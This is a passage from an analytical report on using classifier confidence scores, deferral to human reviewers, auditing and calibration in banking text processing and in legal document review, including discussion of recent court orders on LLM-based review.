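The bank could also hide the AI's prediction on deferred cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with conservation data and found that people became significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred a case but weren't shown its prediction. In a randomised experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. On a fraud desk, where misses are the more expensive mistake, that could cancel the benefit. The bank should test the wording of the deferral notice on its own staff and count missed fraud separately.

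There is some evidence that prediction sets help people when there are many labels. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online participants to get no help, a fixed list of the three most likely labels, or a conformal prediction set. The fixed lists and the conformal sets contained the right label about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 labels) and grew when the model was less certain. People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed lists on all three tasks, which were classifying pictures, emotions in online comments, and names in sentences.

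The experiment didn't compare the sets with a single label plus a calibrated probability, which most banks would otherwise show. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set isn't clearly defined. A reviewer can multiply a calibrated probability by the cost of an error, but has no comparable rule for using a set unless they only care about the worst case. When there are only two possible labels, a reviewer who sees a set containing both learns only that the system deferred the case.

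The safest design is to have reviewers answer before they see the classifier's label. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the label, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. These steps take time, so the bank has to measure the desk's capacity while reviewers are following them.

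### When deferral helps some customers more than others

Jones and colleagues showed in 2021, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, that abstaining on uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, and can even lower accuracy for some of them. It happens when a classifier's mistakes on one group are confident ones. Suppose a bank gets 9,000 messages in a common language and 1,000 in a rarer one, and defers the least confident 10% of each:

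| Language | Errors before deferral | Errors among deferred messages | Errors among auto-decided messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 360 of 900 | 90 of 8,100 (1.1%) |
| Rarer | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) |

The overall error rate falls from 5.5% to 2%, but customers who write in the rarer language go from twice the error rate of other customers to nine times. If the deferred messages in their language had contained only 5 errors, the error rate among their remaining messages would have risen to 10.6%.

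Setting a separate threshold for each language can even out the error rates, but customers whose language then needs more review would wait longer. Reviewers can also introduce disparities. In Green and Chen's experiment, the risk score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions under some conditions. A bank should therefore compare groups on selective risk, deferral rate, waiting time and the accuracy of the final decision, because groups can be treated equally on one of these measures and unequally on another.

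### Auditing the cases nobody reads

Mistakes in automatically decided cases go unnoticed unless someone checks them, because reviewers see and correct only the deferred cases. Saketos and colleagues describe the problem this creates for a system that learns from reviews. If answers at a certain score are correct 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that the first five a reviewer checks are all correct. The system may then start accepting every answer at that score, which means it gets no more labels that would reveal the 20% that are wrong. Their method avoids this by assuming low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve some reviews for learning.

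A simpler remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of auto-decided cases every month, mixed in with the deferred ones so that nobody can tell them apart. Law firms do something similar, called elusion sampling, with documents they have set aside. The bank's 90% threshold leaves 15 errors in 9,700 auto-decided messages. An audit of 500 of these would find 0.8 errors on average and none in 46% of months, so an audit with no errors proves little.

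If the bank investigates whenever it finds four or more errors, it will have a false alarm in under 1% of months. It will notice a tenfold rise in the error rate 95% of the time, but a doubling only 7% of the time. At $10 a review, the audit costs $5,000 a month, nearly as much as the $5,700 the deferral rule costs in reviews and remaining errors. Obvious messages take less time to read than doubtful ones, so the actual cost may be lower. The bank should still reserve time for the audit, even in busy months when staff will most want to skip it, because a new scam may be causing the extra work.

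### What each signal misses

Suppose a new scam brings 50 extra fraud reports in a month, and the classifier labels all of them "other" with 99.9% confidence. The number of missed fraud reports rises from 5 to 55.

| Signal | Normal month | Month with the new scam | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 3.0% | 3.0% | Confident mistakes |
| Share of deferred labels that reviewers change | 34% | 34% | Mistakes on auto-decided cases |
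| Errors in an audit of 500 auto-decided cases | 0.8 expected | 3.3 expected | Small changes and rare errors |
| Customers who complain again | At most 5 about missed fraud | Up to 55 | People who give up or haven't noticed the theft |
| Difference between new messages and test messages | Small | Perhaps still small | Familiar wording that now needs a different label |

The deferral rate and the overrides show nothing. The audit finds at least four errors in only 43% of such months. Repeat complaints are probably the best early sign, although each one means a customer has already waited too long. The bank should link every complaint to the classifier's original answer.

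The deferral rate is still worth tracking because it takes no extra work to measure and changes quickly. With 10,000 messages a month, the number of deferrals would vary by chance between about 267 and 333 in most months, so 400 would call for an explanation. Overrides are harder to interpret. If reviewers change 10% of labels instead of 34%, the classifier may have improved on hard cases, or the reviewers may have started approving labels too readily. Hiding a few messages with known answers in the queue can show which happened.

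One way to detect distribution shift without labels is to train a small program to distinguish this month's messages from those in the test set. If it does no better than guessing, the wording hasn't changed much. But this scam's 50 messages are only 0.5% of the 10,050 total, so the overall comparison may barely change. Looking for small clusters of near-identical new messages would find the scam sooner. Comparing wording also raises alarms over harmless changes, such as customers starting to ask about a new savings account, and it can't show whether accuracy has fallen, which requires labels.

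### When to recalibrate and when to stop

Recalibration is the right fix when confidence scores still rank errors well but no longer match actual accuracy. If only 75 of 100 flags made at 90% confidence are now correct, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 66% to 83%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The bank should recalibrate on recent labelled messages, then retest its threshold on a separate set of them. If only the base rate has changed, the odds correction is enough.

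Recalibration can't separate the 50 missed reports of the new scam from thousands of correctly labelled messages, because they all have the same 99.9% score and any adjustment would change them equally. The bank should have people review messages that resemble the scam until it has enough labelled examples to retrain the classifier.

Conditions for stopping should be in writing before launch, along with the name of someone who can stop the system without asking permission. Suppose the bank's limit on selective risk is 0.5%. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, an audit of 500 would find six or more errors only about 4% of the time, so six errors are good evidence that the system has exceeded it. Some events justify stopping without any statistics:

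- the vendor has changed the model and nobody has tested the new version
- the scores are missing or have the wrong format
- deferred messages are waiting past their deadline and the fallback isn't working
- one error has done serious harm, and the same cause could affect other customers

Stopping everything may be impossible, since reviewers who read 400 messages a month can't read 10,000. The bank can instead stop the actions that are hardest to undo, such as clearing fraud reports automatically, or return to its old telephone menu for a while. Meanwhile, the classifier can keep labelling messages without anyone acting on the labels. To restart with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 0.5%, the bank would need to check at least 598 recent cases above the threshold and find no errors. If it finds any, it would need to check more.

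## Finance: filings, news, customer messages and financial documents

Banks also act on software's interpretation of text outside the fraud desk. Complaint teams use classifiers to sort complaints by product and issue, and researchers have tried to predict how the company will respond, as *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) explains. As part of their checks against money laundering, compliance teams search for "adverse media", news that links a customer to crime or corruption. Other programs extract names from company filings, or amounts and dates from invoices and statements. Extraction has no fixed list of labels, but each extracted name or amount is either right or wrong, so a bank can score, test and defer it as it would a label.

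An extraction error can cause harm several steps later. Suppose a program reads a loan agreement and mistakes the lender's parent company for the borrower. A screening program then searches the news for that company, finds nothing negative, and reports with 99% confidence that it is clean. That answer may well be right, but nobody has screened the borrower. The 99% describes only the screening step and doesn't account for the earlier extraction error.

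Customers can sometimes stop an error before it spreads. In the app that *Banking Done Right* describes, a message labelled as a payment request leads to follow-up questions before any money moves. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, den Hengst, Wolter and colleagues (2024), a team that includes staff of the Dutch bank ING, use prediction sets to decide when to ask. If several labels remain possible, the system asks the customer which one is right. If it is too uncertain to ask, it can reject the message as ambiguous. With an invoice or a filing, there is usually no customer to ask, so the bank has to rely more on the confidence score.

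### Names in filings, news and tweets

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* tested whether confidence scores still work when the kind of text changes. The researchers trained programs to find the names of people, organisations and places, using about 1,000 sentences from agreements filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator. They then tested the programs on 299 sentences from other filings, 300 from financial news and 300 tweets. The tweets covered general topics, so they are an extreme case and don't represent investors' posts about shares.

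One program was BERT, an older language model that labels each word in a sentence. Another was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small LLM that lists the names it finds. F1 combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of names in the text that the program found. A perfect score in this table is 100.

| Measure | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, F1 | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
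| BERT, error-detection AUROC | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| BERT, ECE | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, F1 | 37.4 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen, AUROC of the whole output's probability | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, AUROC of the name's own probability | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, AUROC of agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

On filings, accepting only the more confident half of the names BERT identified raised the share that were correct from 66.7% to 98.7%. On news and tweets, BERT made many more errors, and its confidence score was much less useful for finding them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise, so a bank that monitored only ECE would have missed the problem.

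The researchers conclude that Qwen, the weaker program, gives the more useful confidence score when the text changes. This holds for error ranking, but it doesn't justify choosing Qwen for news, where BERT's F1 was still far higher.

Qwen's output on filings contained an error in 34.3% of sentences. Abstaining on all but the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the observed error rate to under 2%. But that 40% is only about 120 sentences, and two errors in 120 show only that the true rate is probably under about 5%.

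Many of those sentences may also have contained no names, since the researchers counted an empty list as correct when there was nothing to find. Qwen found only about 100 of the 295 names in the filings but got about 196 of the 299 sentences right, so roughly half of its correct sentences, or more, probably had no names. The names it extracted were much less reliable. Even after the researchers dropped the least confident 40%, only 56% of the rest were right. For a bank that wants the names, the 56% figure is the more relevant one.

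On news, abstention reduced the share of sentences with an error from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could be used to pick out a usefully large group of error-free ones. Better scores would hardly have helped, because at that error rate even a perfect ranking of errors would require deferring 94% of the sentences to keep selective risk at 10%.

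### Why the scores failed on new text

Qwen writes its list of names in a fixed format, full of brackets, quotation marks and field names. The whole-output score averages the log probabilities of all these tokens:

score = exp((ln p(token 1) + … + ln p(token n)) / n)

Once the model has learned the format, it gives the punctuation a probability close to 1 whatever the text is about. Suppose an output has 17 punctuation tokens and a three-token name, and each token in the name has a probability of 0.5. The score is 0.5^(3/20), or 0.90. If the name is instead a single token with a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.2^(1/18), or 0.91. The second name scores higher despite its lower per-token probability because it is shorter. The same score computed on only the name's tokens would be 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

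This explanation fits the results on tweets, where the whole-output score averaged above 0.9 even for wrong answers and the name's own probability worked better. But it can't be complete, because the output has the same punctuation on filings, where the whole-output score ranked errors best. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen showed a similar pattern on filings and news, but on tweets all its scores were about equally poor, at 0.64 to 0.66. The researchers trained that version only once, so small differences in its results mean little.

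Agreement among five samples failed in another way. On both news and tweets, accuracy fell in the most confident group instead of rising. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Qwen kept labelling conspicuous capitalised words as organisations or people in all five samples, which produced full agreement on wrong answers. Expected calibration error did not reveal this problem. It was only 0.10 to 0.12 for agreement, compared with 0.36 or more for the name's own probability, so agreement would look like the safer basis for a threshold. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers would rely on the group where accuracy fell.

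Abstention did help with one serious kind of error, invented names. Between 4% and 8% of the names Qwen extracted did not appear in the sentence. The least confident third of its names included 61% of these inventions on filings and 67% on tweets, but only 39% on news, little more than the 33% expected by chance.

The researchers recommend first checking whether a text is of a familiar kind, then using confidence scores only for familiar texts and sending the rest to people. They did not build or test such a check. However, a bank often knows where a document came from, so it can, for example, send all tweets to an analyst without a statistical test.

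### Fields on invoices and order forms

Banks also want to extract amounts, dates and account numbers from documents and pass them on without anyone checking. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), all from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested this in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* on public collections of real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Two models that read images, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, extracted the fields and stated a confidence for each. These confidence scores, and agreement among five samples, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74.

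Jin and colleagues then trained an error predictor that adds evidence from the page:

- Text recognition: is the print sharp, and does separate text-recognition software read the same characters?
- Layout: is the value where this field usually appears on similar documents?
- Validity: is the date or currency valid, and do the net amount and the tax add up to the total?

The predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.91 to over 0.99. Most of its scores depended on layout and text recognition, and the most influential single signal was how many similar documents the system had seen.

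Repeated sampling can't replace these checks because a model may repeat the same mistake. When asked for the issue date of a broadcast confirmation, Gemini returned the print date from the footer with a stated confidence of 99.5%, even though the page was legible. A model that confuses these two dates will probably do so every time it is asked. The layout check uses evidence from outside the model by comparing the answer with where issue dates appeared on earlier documents, and the predictor gave the footer date a score of 0.08.

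Jin and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate among automatically approved fields at or below a limit. With a limit of 10%, the results were:

| Documents | Fields extracted correctly | Approved using the model's own signals | Approved using the page checks | Most that perfect ranking would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 52–54% | 0–2% | 39–43% | 57–60% |
| Synthetic invoices | 60–64% | 0–7% | 66–71% | 67–71% |
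| Advertising forms | 63–64% | 0–3% | 61–67% | 70–71% |

The last column follows from the first. If 60% of the fields are right and at most a tenth of the approved ones may be wrong, coverage can't exceed 0.60 / 0.90, or 67%. On synthetic invoices the predictor almost reached this maximum, so a better confidence score could add little coverage there, and any larger gain would require more accurate extraction. The paper describes extraction as largely solved, which seems inconsistent with the first column. Having a second model read the page and keeping whichever value scored higher raised coverage on real invoices to 49%.

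These percentages are for individual fields, but a bank pays whole invoices. The real invoices had about ten fields each, so at 40% coverage the system approves about four and a person still has to open the invoice to check the other six. If one approved field in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of invoices will contain a wrong value that nobody has checked (1 − 0.9^4 = 34%). Errors probably cluster on bad scans, which would lower that figure. Still, Jin and colleagues call even a single wrongly approved value a critical error. With a limit of 5%, the page checks approved only 21% of the fields on real invoices.

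The predictor also can't detect forged invoices. If a fraudster copies a supplier's layout and changes the account number, the system can still read the invoice perfectly.

### A vendor's version of the same idea

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes ExtractConf, a similar error predictor from the financial software company Perfios. The results are the company's own. ExtractConf gives GPT-4o two prompts for each document. One asks for each field by name, which makes the model more likely to invent a value when the field is missing. The other asks what the document contains, which tends to miss inconspicuous fields. Unlike five samples from the same prompt, the two prompts tend to fail in different ways, so disagreement between them helps predict errors.

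On 267 test fields from real invoices, the AUROC was:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Predictor trained on token probabilities alone | 0.880 |
| Predictor trained on text-recognition signals alone | 0.896 |
| ExtractConf, with all signals | 0.928 |

Most of the improvement comes from training a predictor on fields that someone has marked right or wrong. Replacing the plain average with a predictor that uses only token probabilities adds 0.175, and all the other signals together add 0.048. Jin and colleagues also compare a trained predictor with untrained signals, so their result may overstate how much the page checks contribute. Text recognition scores 0.016 higher than token probabilities, and Kumar argues from this that the document causes the errors rather than the model, but 267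 fields are too few to establish such a small difference.

ExtractConf's scores ranked errors well but were poorly calibrated until Kumar recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which cut ECE from 0.199 to 0.034. Kumar then applied the predictor to 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining it. AUROC fell to 0.858 and ECE was 0.237, but recalibrating on labelled receipts brought ECE down to about 0.03. So error ranking largely carried over to a new type of document, but calibration needed new labels. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough, but the test doesn't show this because Kumar fitted each recalibration on four-fifths of the receipts, or about 660 fields.

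A buyer should also ignore the paper's headline accuracy at 80% coverage because it is arithmetically impossible. With 26.6% of the fields wrong, even perfect ranking could reach only about 92% accuracy at that coverage.

### Sentiment in financial news

Calibration results for whole texts are harder to find. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, provide some for ModernFinBERT, which labels financial news as bullish (good news for the economy or a company), bearish (bad news) or neutral. They compared its labels with a reference set for 2,700 texts from the New York Times:

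| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 354 | 54% | 45% |
| 60–75% | 389 | 68% | 47% |
| 75–90% | 570 | 84% | 54% |
| 90% or more | 1,387 | 97% | 66% |

The ECE over these four groups is about 0.26. Agreement rises with confidence, so the score contains some information. But a bank that accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would discard half the texts and still disagree with the reference on a third of the rest. Overall agreement was 57.7%, lower than the 62.9% that a program would have scored by labelling every text neutral.

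ChatGPT, not human experts, produced the reference labels, so some of the disagreements may be ChatGPT's mistakes. But for the most confident group to be as accurate as its scores imply, ChatGPT would have to be wrong on at least 31% of those texts. That seems unlikely unless the two models' labels reflect different definitions of "bullish" and "bearish", which is possible. A bank would need labels from its own analysts to find out.

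Lis and colleagues used the labels to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. Adding the news variables to a basic forecasting model improved it in only 2 of 33 combinations of share and time horizon, and neither improvement passed a stricter test. They point out that the news may have contained no useful signal, or that misclassified articles may have obscured it, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell which.

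*SenseAI* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training financial sentiment models, reports an even worse result, with essentially no relationship between confidence and label quality. Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026) state clearly that they simulated all the numbers in the *FinAbstain* tables to illustrate a design. The tables show a market-forecasting system with excellent calibration that abstains on 28% of cases, but they are not evidence that the system works.

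### Complaints and adverse media

No published study seems to test the calibration of classifiers that handle complaints or adverse media. For complaints, the closest is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which tests whether a system makes the same decision when a complaint is reworded. Priest took 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's public database and had two LLMs rewrite each one in 36 styles, as if by people of different ages, education levels, incomes and locations, without changing the facts. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a decision model that outputs probabilities, then assigned each version no action, a non-monetary remedy or a monetary remedy.

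Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. Few complaints get money at all, so even low rates like these can affect a large share of awards. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the texts, so when one version received money, another would have been refused about 22% of the time (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). Some rewrites changed a fact, but leaving out the ones that two other LLMs flagged made little difference.

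Using a probability instead of a label barely helped. Priest set a threshold on Jev's probability so that it awarded money as often as GPT-4o-mini, and decisions still differed 3.3% of the time. In about a quarter of the complaints for which Jev chose the same remedy in all 36 versions, the probability of money varied by more than 10 percentage points. Wording can therefore move a complaint across the threshold if it is close, and a bank should consider sending such complaints to a person. Priest also tried referring the 20% most uncertain cases and detected no difference between writing styles in who was referred, though one may still exist.

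Differences between groups were small. Complaints written in the style of older, more educated or wealthier people received money more often, by less than half a percentage point. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social status, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

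The study can't measure the models' accuracy or calibration, because the database records what companies did and not what they should have done. The instructions gave the share of complaints that had led to money as about 3%, but the two GPT models awarded money for 8.6% and 11.4% of complaints. Including the base rate in an LLM's instructions evidently doesn't ensure that its answers will match it.

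*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an LLM agent built to replace keyword searches, which raise many false alarms. The agent searches the web for a person, reads the results and calculates a risk score. The paper reports that the score separates high-risk people, such as those on sanctions lists, from a comparison group of names from academic sources. Separating these groups is easier than screening a bank's customers, most of whom have no news coverage and some of whom share a name with a criminal. The result also doesn't show how many customers with a given score have a criminal connection, which a compliance officer needs to know to decide whom to investigate.

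### What a bank could do with these results

The extraction studies can help a bank choose which methods to try. If an LLM extracts names, the bank should score both the name's tokens and the whole output, and compare the two scores on each type of text. If it extracts data from invoices, an error predictor that takes the page as input is well worth testing, provided staff have already marked enough past extractions as right or wrong. Two teams working with different models found that such predictors did much better than the model's own uncertainty signals, but each team had an interest in its own method doing well, and both used the same public collection of real invoices.

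A bank could not take its thresholds from these papers, because BERT's confidence score was much worse at identifying its errors on news than on filings, and Kumar had to recalibrate ExtractConf's probabilities separately for invoices and receipts. The tests are also too small to support strict limits on error rates. To claim that fewer than 1% of approved amounts are wrong, a bank needs at least 299 approved amounts without an error, but Kumar's test set had only 267 fields in total, including fields other than amounts.

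A bank would have almost no evidence to start from when judging confidence scores for customers' messages. NatWest's study of problem payments reports accuracy but not calibration, and Priest measured consistency without correct answers to compare against. A bank that wants to use a confidence score to freeze accounts or refuse refunds will have to label its own messages first. The model-risk guidance on comparing outputs with real outcomes would lead it to do this anyway. Until then, it can use the classifier to decide which specialist reads a message first, and leave decisions about accounts and refunds to the specialist.

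## Law: document review and case-outcome classification

Litigation lawyers already label a random sample of their own documents to measure what the classifier missed, which banks would have to start doing. The practice developed alongside predictive coding, which American lawyers call technology-assisted review, or TAR. A federal judge in New York first approved TAR in 2012 (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). Some parties now let an LLM make the final decision on most documents. Sampling works for an LLM too, but it tests the review as a whole and doesn't produce a confidence score for any one document.

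### Recall, precision and elusion

In an American lawsuit, a document is "responsive" if the other side's request covers it. Here "relevant" means the same thing. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, treat recall as the measure of completeness and precision as the measure of accuracy:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents in the collection

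precision = relevant documents found / all documents the software marked relevant

elusion = relevant documents among the discarded ones / all discarded documents

Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents, marks 10,000 as relevant and discards 90,000. Lawyers read the 10,000 and agree that 8,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. To know recall exactly, they would have to read the other 90,000 as well. Instead they read a random sample of 1,500 and find 15 relevant documents. Elusion is therefore about 1%, which suggests that the software missed about 900 documents:

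estimated recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 900) = 90%

A standard 95% interval for elusion runs from 0.56% to 1.64%, or about 500 to 1,480 missed documents. Recall could therefore be between roughly 84% and 94%.

Elusion is easy to misread without the number of relevant documents found. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion would mean a recall of 1,000 / 1,900, or 53%. A program that discarded documents at random would also have 1% elusion in a collection where 1% of documents are relevant.

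American courts have not settled on a required level of recall. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, cite a 2024 order in litigation over assaults on Uber passengers. The order required disclosure of recall and of the share of relevant documents in the collection, but set no target for either. The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger writes that courts have generally accepted recall of 70% to 80% (Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*). A court would therefore probably accept the review in the example, which missed about one relevant document in ten.

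That standard would be far too low for privileged documents. If software caught 90% of them and nobody checked the rest, the client would hand one in ten to the opponent.

### Why the sample can't vouch for one document

The 1% elusion rate is an average over 90,000 documents, ranging from canteen menus with almost no chance of being relevant to emails that the software nearly kept. A lawyer can't use the sample to work out how likely a particular document is to be relevant, or to find the other 885 or so missed documents. Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so it doesn't show whether the missing ones are duplicate meeting invitations or the email that would decide the case.

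A score for each document would help. Suppose 18,000 of the discarded documents had borderline scores and 72,000 had very low ones, and the sample of 1,500 divides like this:

| Score | Discarded | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 18,000 | 300 | 12 | 720 |
| Very low | 72,000 | 1,200 | 3 | 180 |

If lawyers read all the borderline documents, they would find about 720 more relevant ones and raise recall to about 98%. They would read 25 documents for each relevant one they found, and the court or the client can judge whether that is worth the money.

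Relativity aiR, an LLM-based review tool, gives each document a score that indicates how strongly relevant it is, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). The tool also writes an explanation and lists assumptions or missing facts that could reverse its prediction. Strength of relevance differs from the probability that a label is right, because a document can be only slightly relevant yet very easy to label. Before using the score for deferral, a firm would have to compare it with lawyers' labels.

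### When the labels are too narrow

A recall estimate also depends on how the lawyers define relevance. If their definition is too narrow, the software learns it, and the lawyers apply it again when they check the discarded documents. They could honestly report 90% recall while withholding half of what the opponent had asked for.

In a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against Uber, the company's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as responsive. The FTC thought the reviewers were being too strict, while Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad. On 2 July 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive when they first trained the software. He saw no way to settle the disagreement without data, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of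 Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline for producing the documents was 11 days away.

A sample of 300 rejected documents is enough to reveal a serious problem. If 5% of the documents Uber's reviewers rejected should have been accepted, the FTC would expect to find about 15 of them in the sample. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. But there are nine rejected documents for every accepted one, so even 1% would mean about nine wrongly rejected documents for every hundred accepted.

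### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

One day before the Uber order, the same federal court in Northern California published a decision about a document review in which an LLM had replaced most of the human readers. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn told them it would narrow its documents with 25 search strings and then use Relativity aiR, which it had not trained on labelled examples, to make the final decisions on relevance. People would check samples from each category.

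The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's output. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused for two reasons. The parties' agreed order on electronic documents required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use technology-assisted review, and she counted aiR as a form of it. The plaintiffs had also identified no specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. They had pointed only to the number of documents aiR would review, 204,444, which she held was not enough (eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026)).

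DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. Beeler let LinkedIn continue, but she didn't have to rule on whether the AI could make those decisions because the plaintiffs had not objected to it. Toal and colleagues note that she never said she was approving the technology. Her order also doesn't bind other courts, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes. Nobody in the case presented evidence of the tool's accuracy, so a vendor can't cite the decision as proof that it works.

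Beeler also let LinkedIn apply its search strings before the LLM review. The plaintiffs had not shown that the strings were too narrow, and without the strings LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of files from 19 people. If search strings catch 80% of the relevant documents and the LLM finds 90% of those, the whole process has a recall of only 72%. Recall estimated from a sample of the LLM's discarded documents would still be about 90%, because that sample leaves out everything the search strings removed. The lawyers should therefore also sample the documents that matched no search string.

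### An agreed protocol for review by AI

In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, another case in the same court, the parties agreed to disclose much more (No. 4:25-cv-09361; eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026). Book authors are suing Cerebras, best known for AI chips, because they believe it trained its language models on pirated books. In early July 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved the parties' agreed protocol for handling electronic documents. Twigger says it is the first protocol she has seen that treats review by generative AI as its own category.

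Under the protocol, a party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs
- the written instructions, with any change marked up within three business days
- how the system produces scores, the thresholds, and the number of documents in each category, including "uncertain"
- the recall, precision and elusion of the review, and the share of relevant documents in the collection

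The order requires people to confirm every privilege decision, and the party using the AI must check for invented content. That party may withhold instructions that are genuinely proprietary, but it must list them and let the other side's lawyers inspect them. If it applies search terms before the AI, it must say so in advance and let the opponent sample the documents those terms excluded. Under the order, handing over a privileged document doesn't waive the privilege, which makes that mistake less harmful, although the opponent may still have read the document.

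The sample of discarded documents must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula, which assumes the worst case of a 50% rate, gives

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

A five-point margin would need a sample of about 384 documents. Twigger considers the stricter margin demanding. Yet if the lawyers in the earlier example had read 2,401 discarded documents instead of 1,500 and again found 1% relevant, the range for recall would have narrowed only from 84–94% to about 86–93%.

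If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss it and take corrective measures. Twigger calls this limit aggressive too, but how strict it is depends on the collection. With 8,000 relevant documents found and 90,000 discarded, 3% elusion means a recall of 75%, within the range she considers acceptable. With only 1,000 found, recall would be 27%. The parties must also report recall, which is a better safeguard than elusion.

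ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reads too much into the Cerebras order when it presents the two cases as a split between judges over whether generative AI is just another kind of TAR. Illman approved a deal that nobody opposed. The article is sounder when it advises parties who want an opponent's error figures to negotiate for them at the start of the case. The parties in *Schulte* had agreed on their order in 2023 and didn't try to amend it.

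### Whether to disclose the figures

Lawyers who oppose disclosure rely on a general rule against "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched its files. Such information rarely bears on who should win, and arguing about it costs money. Toal and colleagues add that the party holding the documents usually knows best how to search them. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that an LLM is only another prediction engine in a familiar process and needs no special rules. An opponent could also use the LLM's written instructions to learn how the lawyers see the case. Berman and colleagues compare these instructions to the guidance that firms write for human reviewers, which courts generally protect.

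The main argument for disclosure is that the rule requires evidence the opponent can't get. The opponent must identify a specific deficiency before it can obtain the error figures, but it has never seen the discarded documents. With older TAR, a judge can at least order the other side to hand over some training examples, as Hixson did. LinkedIn's tool had no training examples, so the written instructions and the checking samples were the main evidence of how it worked.

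The objection about revealing lawyers' thinking is strong for the instructions but weak for the sample results. An opponent learns nothing about strategy from "We read 1,500 discarded documents and 15 were relevant," and disclosing this takes little work if the firm has already done the sampling. A court could reasonably order a party to disclose those counts and the number of relevant documents found, while protecting the instructions. The opponent would still need to see some rejected documents to check whether the labels were too narrow.

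Disclosure rules could also lead a party that expects to hand over its error rate not to measure it, unless the court requires the measurement as well. The full Cerebras protocol would be too expensive for many litigants. Twigger thinks only well-resourced parties with sophisticated vendors could comply, and suspects the lawyers accepted it because some of them had fought at length over the same questions in lawsuits against OpenAI. For a smaller case, one random sample of the discarded documents and a short written report would provide most of the benefit.

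### Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

Researchers have also built classifiers that predict the outcome of a case from its facts. A law firm might use one to decide which claims to take on. If it wrongly predicts that a claim will fail, the firm may turn away someone whose rights a state has violated. If it wrongly predicts that a claim will succeed, the client may spend time and money on a case that fails.

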